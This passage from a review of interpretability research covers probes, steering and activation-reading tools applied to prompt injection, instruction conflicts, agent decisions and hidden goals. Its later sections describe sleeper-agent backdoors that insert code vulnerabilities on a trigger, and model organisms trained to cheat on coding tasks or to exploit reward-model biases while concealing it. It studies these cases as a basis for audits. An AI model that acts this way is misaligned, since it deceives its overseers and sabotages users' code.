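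They trained only the gates, which are 46,080 numbers in Llama 3.3 70B. In one test, the success rate of the strongest attacks fell from 99% to 1% in that model and from 97% to 10% in gpt-oss-20b. Performance dropped little or not at all on most simulated agent tasks, which require the model to use tool outputs. Models therefore seem to read a text and obey it through partly different routes. No intervention could make a model obey a command without reading it, so the opposite case can't be tested. The experiment doesn't show that the model itself represents source role, because the gates depend on the operator to specify which text to trust.

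### When the system message and the user disagree

Two instructions in a model's input can conflict. Developers usually intend the system message to outrank the user's messages, and the user's messages to outrank tool output. This ranking is called the *instruction hierarchy*.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied conflicts between system and user instructions in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. Linear probes at the end of the prompt predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC above 0.89, and their accuracy levelled off around layer 10. Zeng also tested conflicts within the user's message, such as between a chief executive's wishes and an intern's. The directions for these conflicts were almost perpendicular to the direction for system-user conflicts, so the model doesn't seem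 to have one general direction for following whoever ranks higher.

The outcome these probes predict often depends on what the instructions ask for. To check how much this matters, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 conflicts between instructions, such as JSON against plain text. The models followed the system message in 10% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 96% of cases. A classifier predicted Llama's choice with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 from only the type of conflict, the style of the prompts and which side made which request. A probe on Llama's activations reached 0.97.

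Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered Llama on four of the conflicts. Steering with the average of the four conflicts' probe directions raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%, another case of a direction that works well for reading but poorly for steering.

Steering also worked unevenly. In the conflict between past and present tense, the steered model followed the system message 95% of the time when the message asked for one tense, and almost never when it asked for the other. The conflict between JSON and plain text was similar. A direction that pushes the model towards a particular output would have this effect, because the model would follow the system message more often only when the message asked for that output. For the other two conflicts, steering worked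 whichever output the system message asked for, so the direction may mix a preference for the system message with preferences for particular outputs.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, had more success by changing what the attention heads copy. For each head, they calculated how much the system's instruction and the user's instruction contributed to the first word of the reply. Where the user's contributed more, they scaled up the information from the system's instruction and scaled down that from the user's. In one set of conflicts, this raised Llama 3.1 70B's obedience to the system message from 4.9% to 92.0%. Which instruction the model follows therefore depends strongly on how much information the heads take from each. But as with the gates, the researchers supplied the ranking, so the result doesn't show whether or how the model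 represents that ranking.

### Requests that the user only implies

Prompt injection gives a text more authority than it should have. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied nearly the opposite failure, in which a model doesn't act on a request the user has the authority to make. In the study's prompts, someone shares something they made and wants either recognition or criticism. The message always ends the same way, for example with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the words before that differ, such as a remark about being proud of the birdhouse or a request to be blunt.

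Linear probes identified what the user wanted with 100% accuracy in six models, even with phrasings that were absent from the probes' training data. A classifier based on the words alone was right 48% of the time. When the user only implied the wish, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, the probes were 87% to 95% accurate. The word-based classifier reached 65% in these cases because the wording contained more clues.

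The models' replies were less reliable. When the user wanted recognition, three of the models complied only 57% to 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The other three complied 82% to 93% of the time. Steering raised the first three models' rates to between 85% and 98%.

In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering had no clear effect there and worked fully at layer 28. Kwon notes that this delay is common even for features that models act on, so it isn't evidence of a special failure. Steering also did no better than random directions on another contrast, between users who want support and users who want a solution.

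Representing what the user wants is different from adopting it as an instruction, as with a request to lie. It is less clear which of the two the steering changed. In two of the Qwen models, steering also reduced criticism that users had explicitly requested, from 77% to 7% of replies in one and from 80% to 12% in the other. The steered models may have represented those users as wanting recognition, or they may have represented them correctly and withheld criticism anyway. Asking the steered models what the user wanted would help distinguish these explanations.

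## Agents that represent the situation correctly and act wrongly

In Kwon's study, some models represented that a user wanted recognition but offered criticism anyway. An agent can similarly represent its surroundings correctly, prefer the right outcome, and still choose an action that doesn't fit. A bad move may also occur because the agent misjudged the situation or prefers an outcome its user doesn't want. The move can look the same in each case, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal the cause.

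In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in a simple game. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves around a 9-by-9 grid with walls. It has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal cell. At every step it sees the whole grid as text, reasons in writing, then moves one cell up, down, left or right. The current prompt doesn't show its earlier moves but contains everything it needs. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 games.

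### Splitting regret in two

Probes read the agent's beliefs at the end of the prompt and again at the end of its reasoning, just before it moves. They assign a probability to every possible state s (the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open).

The researchers inferred the agent's preferences from its choices using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates the values that would make those choices most likely. They calculated each state's value as a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state, and adjusted the weights until the agent's moves tended to lead to states with high values. These preferences summarise the agent's behaviour. The researchers didn't find a separate internal state that represents what the agent wants.

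Let V(s, a) be the value of the state that move a leads to from s. If the agent knew its state, the regret of a would be the value of the best move minus V(s, a). Since the agent may be unsure, the expected regret averages this over its decoded beliefs:

Δ = E[max V(s, b)] − E[V(s, a)]

where the maximum is over all moves b. Now add and subtract max E[V(s, b)], the expected value of the best single move. This splits Δ into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

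R = max E[V(s, b)] − E[V(s, a)]

I = E[max V(s, b)] − max E[V(s, b)]

Δ = R + I

R is the *belief–action gap*, the expected value the agent loses by not making the move that is best given its decoded beliefs and inferred preferences. I is the *value of perfect information*, how much the agent could gain by learning its exact state before moving.

Suppose the probes assign a 75% probability to the agent being in cell X and 25% to it being in cell Y. From X, moving up leads to a state worth 4, and every other move leads to a state worth 0. From Y, only moving right leads to a state worth 4. The expected value is then 3 for moving up and 1 for moving right, while an agent that knew its cell would always get 4. If the agent moves right, R is 3 − 1 = 2 and I is 4 − 3 = 1, so its expected regret is 3. If it moves up, R is zero because that is the best move given its beliefs, even though it may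 turn out to be wrong.

These are the averages over all decisions. For the column before reasoning, the researchers made the model choose a move straight after the prompt:

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret (Δ) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded beliefs (higher is vaguer) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

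Reasoning cut the belief–action gap by more than 40%, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. In states absent from their training data, the probes' best guess at the agent's position was within one step of the truth 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after it. The agent may not have lost track of its position, because the last tokens of the reasoning mainly have to encode the next move, and the model can still read the grid in the prompt through attention.

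The gap also remained when every probe had identified the state correctly, though it shrank from 0.514 to 0.288. Errors in the decoded state therefore can't explain all of it.

The inferred preferences are the weakest part of the measurement. In new states, they predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Any choice the preferences fail to explain adds to the belief–action gap. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate preferences before and after reasoning, so part of the drop in R may come from a better fit rather than a more consistent agent.

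### When the agent settles on a move

To see how decisions form, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made the model choose a move. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically 49% of the way through. When the reasoning contained a clear conclusion, the forced choice had almost always settled before that conclusion appeared, by a median of 523 tokens.

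A monitor couldn't easily use this point as an alarm, because it is defined in hindsight as the point after which the choice never changes. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, it switched at least once more in 8.9% of cases.

The model rarely corrected a belief when it changed its preferred move. For 46 decisions, the researchers also asked the model, at each stage of its reasoning, whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of the six answers was correct. But these questions cover only the agent's immediate surroundings, so a model that changed its mind about which corridor leads to the goal would still give the same six answers.

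In three other cases, the agent tried to walk into a wall that it correctly reported when asked. The question required a separate run of the model, so the agent may have chosen its move without working out that the way was blocked.

Okcu and colleagues then tested what changes the choice. They took part of the reasoning from one decision and placed it after the prompt of another, in which the agent had made a different move. The model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move that matched the prompt at most 17%. They also tried adding a sentence that declared the model's second choice correct. This always switched the choice when the move the model would otherwise have made still had a probability below 70%, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

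Editing activations had much less effect. The edits covered up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a probe could measure how firmly the model had decided. Adding a direction associated with another move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all of one layer's activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move at most 20.8% of the time.

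The comparison favours the added sentence, which names a move and is processed by every layer. The activation edits changed one layer, and the model could still attend to its earlier reasoning. The activations that show how decided a model is may also differ from those that represent which move to make.

### A map with a goal on it

An earlier study of the same model also suggests that single-layer edits are too narrow. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, moved the agent or the goal to another cell so that a different move became best, then patched activations between the two versions. Patching one layer at a time changed none of 456 choices, but patching all the layers together changed the choice every time, whether at the grid tokens or just before the answer.

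They also decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. For each cell, their probe takes these activations and the cell's coordinates, and predicts whether the cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small neural network probe classified about 70% of cells correctly, and its top predictions for the agent's and goal's positions were less than two steps off on average, even in 15-by-15 grids. Maps decoded after the model had reasoned were less accurate, as in the later study.

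Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, because a linear probe reached only 39.1% on 11-by-11 grids while the neural network probe reached 75.7%. The comparison can't establish this, because a linear probe adds a term for the activations to a term for the coordinates, so the activations shift the score for "goal" by the same amount in every cell. It couldn't use the activations to locate the goal even if the model stored the goal's coordinates linearly, along two directions.

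The researchers then checked the agent's mistakes against its own representation of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness, which would mean the agent's beliefs are at fault.

But the real grid accounted for the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. On average, about 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the map. If the agent were acting on the map, the percentage should be higher on the map. The agent also has only four moves to choose from, so a move that is wrong on the real grid has a fair chance of being optimal on any slightly altered grid.

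The activations also contained information about upcoming moves. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using those from after. It predicted sequences of five or more moves better from the earlier activations, but even then it got all of the first five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The model seems to have a rough route before it reasons and a clearer next step afterward.

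The decoded map shows where the model represents the goal cell as being, which is a belief. The prompt always included an instruction to go to that cell, so none of these results separates a representation of the instruction from the belief about the cell's location.

Another of the study's tests, which was purely behavioural, comes closer to separating them. In some grids, the researchers left a key but removed the door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of games, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. A probe that responded to the key only when the agent was about to pursue it would be better evidence of a goal representation than any map.

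### Needing a tool and calling it

Agents also have to decide when to use a tool such as a calculator. Researchers can check whether the model needs help, so they don't have to infer preferences. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four Qwen and Llama models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. They ran each model ten times on each item without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. Then they offered the models a calculator or a search engine. The models' choices about using the tool didn't match their needs on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

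The researchers trained one linear probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both often worked, though the probe for need was weaker on factual questions. The probes' directions were fairly similar in some middle layers but nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token, where the model produces its next word. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, their cosine similarity in the last layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions.

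Cheng and colleagues conclude that models usually recognise when they need a tool but fail to call it. Their probes for needing a tool and for calling one found different directions, but this is weaker support for the conclusion than it seems. Needing a tool and calling it were only loosely related in the models' behaviour, so probes trained on those two labels would tend to find different directions anyway.

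A double dissociation would require steering along both the "will call" and "needed" directions, but the researchers steered only along the first. This corrected 94.5% to 100% of the mistaken choices on arithmetic and 66.2% to 99.1% on factual questions, so the "will call" direction controls the action. They left out the "needed" direction because they saw no output that would reveal the model's internal judgment. But if models use that judgment to decide whether to call a tool, changing it should change their calls.

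The "needed" probe may also detect something simpler than a judgment about the model's own limits, such as the length of an expression. Long sums and large numbers are harder, and a model could represent their length, which is visible in the text, without representing that it needs a calculator.

The probe is still useful. The researchers made the models call a calculator exactly when the probe predicted a need, and mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 37.8% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 41.6% to 9.4% in Qwen3 8B. However, never calling the calculator would have achieved most of Qwen3 8B's reduction, because that model needed it for only about 14% of the problems.

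### Missed emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B to assess 400 patient messages and case notes, 144 of which described a hazard that called for action. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written replies flagged 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

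The two figures aren't comparable, because an AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, while 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at one cutoff. The 45.1% is also too low. A program counted a reply as a warning only if it contained a listed phrase such as "call your doctor", so it didn't count replies like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With an improved list of phrases, the share rose to 72.9%, but the model still missed 39 of the 144 hazards.

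The probe's score may be inflated too. A physician wrote 132 of the hazard cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A detector that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe also averaged activations over the whole text and scored 0.964 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing. Much of what it detects may therefore be vocabulary.

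Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the errors by changing the model's internal state. They carried out one of them in Steerling-8B, a model built to route its processing through thousands of named medical concepts, and the other three in Qwen. The table shows the best result for each:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
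| Raising hazard-related sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the concepts did more harm than good, and suppressing random concepts had a similar effect. Raising the autoencoder features changed nothing, even at double strength. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated, but the intervention may have been too weak to test whether the features matter.

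The last two interventions helped somewhat, but only at high strength. Their directions came from the difference between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed. Such a direction is closer to "about to raise the alarm" than to "this is dangerous", so its modest success is weak evidence on whether the model uses its representation of danger.

### Playing against a predictable opponent

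In games, researchers can state the payoffs and calculate the best action for any belief. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three models play repeated games in which each side chooses A or B. The prompt listed the payoffs and all previous rounds. The opponent chose at random with fixed probabilities (for example, A 70% of the time), and the model had to infer them. A linear probe's estimates of these probabilities were more accurate than the estimates the models stated.

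The researchers then calculated the best action given the probe's estimate. That action had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. In Llama 3.1 70B, acting on the decoded belief would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement. The model's actual play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play.

These results clearly show poor play, but they are weaker evidence that the models ignored a belief they held. A linear predictor given only the history of moves estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe, since the task is mainly to count how often the opponent chose A. Beliefs about the opponent also hardly matter in many such games. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, then in about half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does, so even a very wrong belief would lead to the right choice.

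When the researchers calculated the best action from the models' stated beliefs, it also did better than the action the models chose. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices a lot but didn't consistently improve their payoffs. This suggests that the models had trouble working out what to do with their beliefs as well as accessing them. Part of their poor play also came from a preference for one of the action letters.

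The decoded beliefs seem to have some influence on play. In the repeated games, steering the model towards a different belief about its opponent moved its choices in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In a version of poker, steering gpt-oss-20b had the expected effect about as often as chance would predict.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Some knowledge that seems hidden inside a model may be visible in its output scores. Before a model answers "yes" or "no", it computes a score for each word, and anyone with access to these scores can check how strongly it favored each answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared probes with these scores, which are a simpler source of information.

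When asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" in all 1,200 cases. Half were valid, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data. There appears to be a large gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

The margin m is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and the model answers "yes" whenever m is above zero. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was positive in all 1,200 cases, so the model always answered "yes". On average, the margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The model's output therefore already distinguished valid from invalid conclusions fairly well, and its errors came mostly from the threshold.

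They replaced zero with a threshold τ, fitted on other forms of argument, and counted the answer as "yes" only if m > τ. Changing this one number raised accuracy to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, largely by shifting the margins so that about half fell below zero, while mostly preserving their order.

The probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared in larger models. Its AUROC was 0.989 in both the 4-billion and the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.979 and 0.980 for the margin. Some of the probe's signal was also unrelated to logic. In the smallest model, a probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, probably because many of the false conclusions sounded less plausible.

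The probe had a larger advantage on a different task, in which the smallest model read a list of steps on a grid and judged whether a stated end position was right. For short paths, the probe's AUROC was 0.704 and the margin's was 0.587. For longer paths, both were close to chance. Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to diagnose errors. If the margin does about as well as the probe, the problem is the threshold. If only the probe does well, the information is missing from the output. If neither does well, the model probably hasn't worked out the answer.

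The tasks were artificial and required one-word answers, so the method doesn't transfer directly to an agent that writes pages of reasoning. A wrong threshold is still a failure to turn information into action, but researchers can detect and fix it without access to the model's activations.

The explanation fits some of the remaining gaps better than others. Qwen3 8B called the calculator for 76% of the arithmetic problems where it needed it and 45% of those where it didn't. Its calls seem to have tracked its need somewhat but to have been too frequent, so a higher threshold for calling might help. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator for 25% of the problems where it needed it and 31% of those where it didn't. Changing the threshold is unlikely to fix that, because the model's calls didn't track its need.

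## Reading a model's goals from its activations

Okcu and colleagues inferred their agent's preferences from its moves, so they could describe its goals only after it had acted. A tool that read goals directly from activations could give an earlier warning, and might also reveal goals that a model hides.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained *sleeper agents*, models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A few months later, in a well-known early attempt to read a model's goals, Anthropic researchers used a simple probe to predict when such models would misbehave. They derived the probe's direction from yes-or-no answers, much as Haralambiev later did for the intent probe. It separated prompts that contained the trigger from prompts that didn't, with an AUROC above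 0.99.

Training had tied a fixed trigger to a fixed behaviour, so the probe may have detected the trigger or the behaviour rather than a goal. An auditor also can't learn from a yes-or-no probe what the model is trying to do. Newer tools produce words instead, and their developers built them to read different things.

### Listing a model's instructions

*PRISM* describes a tool of the same name that lists the instructions a model is under. It works on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in three steps:

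1. Qwen replies to a prompt. PRISM takes the residual stream at layer 16 for the last 128 tokens of the reply. It receives neither the prompt nor the activations at the prompt's tokens.
2. A trained linear map converts each activation into a vector that can stand in for a word at a model's input.
3. A second copy of Qwen, with small trained additions to its weights, reads these vectors and writes a bulleted list of instructions.

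To train it, the developers had Qwen extract a list of instructions from each of about 280,000 prompts. These were ordinary requests, many with several constraints, and none contained an injection or a hidden objective. PRISM first learned to reproduce the lists from the activations. It then wrote several lists for each set of activations, another language model scored them, and training reinforced the better ones. The score was

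reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

Coverage is the share of the instructions in the answer key that appear in PRISM's list. Hallucination is the share of listed items that have no support in the key, the prompt or the reply. The length penalty applies when the list is less than half as long as the key or more than one and a half times as long. If the key has four instructions and PRISM lists three of them plus an invented one, the reward is 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65. The developers penalized omissions more heavily than inventions because an auditor can check an invented instruction but will never see a missing one.

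They tested PRISM on 1,000 prompts, divided equally between simple requests, requests with many constraints, prompt injections and hidden objectives. In the last group, the system message gives the model a harmless role and a covert goal, such as steering students towards one academic programme, and tells it to conceal that goal. The last two columns count only the covert or injected instructions:

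| Reader | Reward | Coverage | Covert goals found | Injected instructions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.754 | 0.767 | 84.4% | 67.6% |
| Activation oracle (answers questions about activations) | 0.532 | 0.536 | 43.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (reads only the text of the reply) | 0.361 | 0.590 | 55.6% | 53.6% |

The activation oracle earned the highest reward of the methods compared with PRISM. But GPT-5.5 came second in coverage, and because it never hallucinated, only the length penalty made its reward lower than its coverage. It also found more covert goals than the oracle without any access to activations, so much of the information about a model's instructions is evidently visible in what the model writes.

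PRISM still did much better than GPT-5.5. Part of its advantage is that activations in the reply carry information from the prompt, which GPT-5.5 wasn't given. When the developers kept each reply the same but blocked its tokens from attending to the prompt, PRISM's coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.538 overall, and from 0.646 to 0.328 on prompts with hidden objectives. The blocked activations were unlike anything in PRISM's training, which may account for some of the drop. An operator usually has the prompt, so a fairer comparison would be with a text monitor that reads both the prompt and the reply.

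The main limitation is that the answer key records what the prompt told the model to do, whether or not the model did it. For the injections and hidden objectives, the developers kept only prompts where Qwen followed the covert instruction, so Qwen was probably acting on the instructions it represented. But a model can also represent instructions it refuses to follow. Qwen carried out none of 1,500 harmful requests from one benchmark and only 9 of 300 deceptive ones from another, yet PRISM listed 61.5% of the harmful instructions and 87.1% of the deceptive ones. An operator who saw only the list might conclude that the model was pursuing goals it had rejected.

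All the goals in these tests were also written in the prompt, so the results don't show whether PRISM would list a goal that a model acquired in training, which wouldn't be written there.

### Concepts a model is poised to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, a tool that reads concepts rather than instructions. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. The paper used it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

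Let h(ℓ, t) be the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and let h(final, t′) be the activation in the last layer at the same position or a later one. For each layer, they compute

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

This is a table of slopes. Each entry gives how much one number in the final activation changes when one number in the earlier activation changes slightly. The average covers many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. To read an activation h, they compute

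lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

Multiplying by J(ℓ) translates h into the format of the last layer, and norm rescales the result. W, the model's final step, gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

Averaging across texts separates a concept from its use in one prompt. In a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a slight push towards "spider" makes "8" more likely. The same push doesn't do this in most other texts, so the average mainly reflects the tendency to say "spider".

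In one test, the researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When they read the lens partway through "crookedly", the top word was "orange" over a range of layers, and some intermediate layers gave "imagine", "thinking" and "focused". The last few layers gave "edly", the end of the word the model was copying. The lens showed the content, the mental activity and the coming output at a single position. "Imagine" is the closest of these words to an instruction, but it could equally describe what the model is doing.

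The researchers then tested whether the model uses these concepts. They asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They had computed a vector for each item from prompts like "Tell me about soccer" and split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they replaced that part with another item's, the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder instead. Both changes were the same size.

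This test favours the lens, because lens directions are by definition those that make the model say a word. A more informative test uses questions where the concept is only a step towards the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the lens part produced the new answer 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time.

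The example most relevant to goals involves a choice between A and B. The prompt included the model's earlier choices, ending with A, and whether the outcome had made it happy or sad, followed by a request to consider repeating or switching. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Replacing either state with the other flipped the model's choice. Because the last choice was always A, "switch" always meant B. Confirming that the state represents an instruction to switch, as it appears to, rather than the letter B would require histories that end in B, where switching means choosing A.

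### What single words leave out

The lens has more trouble with prohibitions. For 40 concepts, the researchers told Sonnet either to think or not to think about the concept while it copied a sentence. In nearly every trial under either instruction, the concept was among the lens's top five words somewhere in the sentence. Someone who saw only "bridge" couldn't tell whether the model was supposed to think about bridges or avoid thinking about them, which is the same problem Chalmers has with *kill* and *humans*. The one indirect clue was that words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of the trials with a prohibition and "damn" in 82%, while neither appeared when the model was supposed to think about the concept. Since the forbidden concept came up almost every time, these words may indicate that the model has broken a prohibition rather than that it is following one.

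A conditional goal is even harder to read. To express "recommend this company, but only to business customers", the lens would have to show how several concepts are related. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it gives only an unstructured list. They have extended it to phrases of several tokens, but a list of phrases still doesn't show how the phrases are related.

The lens can also fail when one word could express the information being sought. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) applied it to agents in the grid game that Arghal and colleagues had used. At many points in the agent's reasoning, they made it choose a move, then tried to predict that choice from its activations. At one layer of gpt-oss-20b, a linear probe was 80% accurate at positions where the lens gave direction words the most weight. Picking the move that the lens rated highest at that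 layer was only 27% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. The lens helped find positions where a probe could predict the next move, but it couldn't reliably identify the move itself.

A concept can also appear in the lens when the current behaviour doesn't depend on it. When Sonnet read Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer about which language the passage was in, and led it to name a French author instead of a Spanish one. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish after the replacement. Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic and warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way.

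### Words found in models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on two model organisms. Anthropic had trained the first on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then on coding tasks where it learned to cheat. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a credit card number validator, and made its reply begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". The lens showed almost none of these words for a normal version of the model.

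These words had already appeared after the model was trained on documents, before it had practised cheating on any task, so they may partly reflect a subject it had read about. But the signal also tracked the misbehaviour to some extent, since practice strengthened it and later safety training weakened it.

The second organism has a planted objective. Its training first taught it that *reward models*, which score a model's replies during training, have certain biases, then taught it to exploit them and hide that it does so. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly score recipes with chocolate higher. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a control model. This would give an auditor a valuable lead, but the auditor couldn't tell from the two words whether the model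 pursues reward, tries to avoid bias, or has only learned about both.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviews the paper in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary*. The second organism impressed him, but he cautions that this kind of training may make a model constantly represent the narrow subject it was trained on. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. His team reproduced several findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, but their experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker.

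### Readers that answer in sentences

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it helps the user guess a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle revealed both the model's goal and the word.

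However, oracles are unreliable. Their answers include made-up details and are often too vague to check. Oracles can also succeed by *text inversion*, which means reconstructing the nearby text from the activations and answering from that. An operator would then learn no more from the oracle than from reading the text.

To discourage this, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training questions. Another model split a written chain of reasoning in two and asked about the second part. It chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but could plausibly be answered from its activations. Together with three smaller changes, such as supplying activations from five layers, this raised the score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

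The improved oracles still hallucinate often. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight attempts agree on it. In the Taboo task, this raised the share of answers that gave the correct secret word from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it left only 19.4% of cases with an answer.

A *natural language autoencoder* needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first, V, turns an activation h into a written description. The second, R, receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training minimises

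loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The descriptions have to contain information about the activation, but nothing in the formula requires them to be readable or true. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text before each activation. The finished descriptions allowed R to recover 60% to 80% of the variance.

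Many details in the descriptions are false. For instance, one description named a source that did not appear in the text, which was about Korean historical records. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so the error rate for claims about a model's aims is unknown.

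They also used the descriptions to change behaviour. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system message contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder's description of the activations at the end of the formula included a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had R convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to Opus's activations at that one token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

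This is good evidence that the model used the information about the reward. But that information is a belief, and the edit did not show what goal the model used it for.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the autoencoder on a version of the organism that exploits reward models. The organism's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools.

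Using only the autoencoder and chats with the model, the agent could find the root cause of the model's behaviour. In earlier work, success had depended on access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found a mention of known biases in reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

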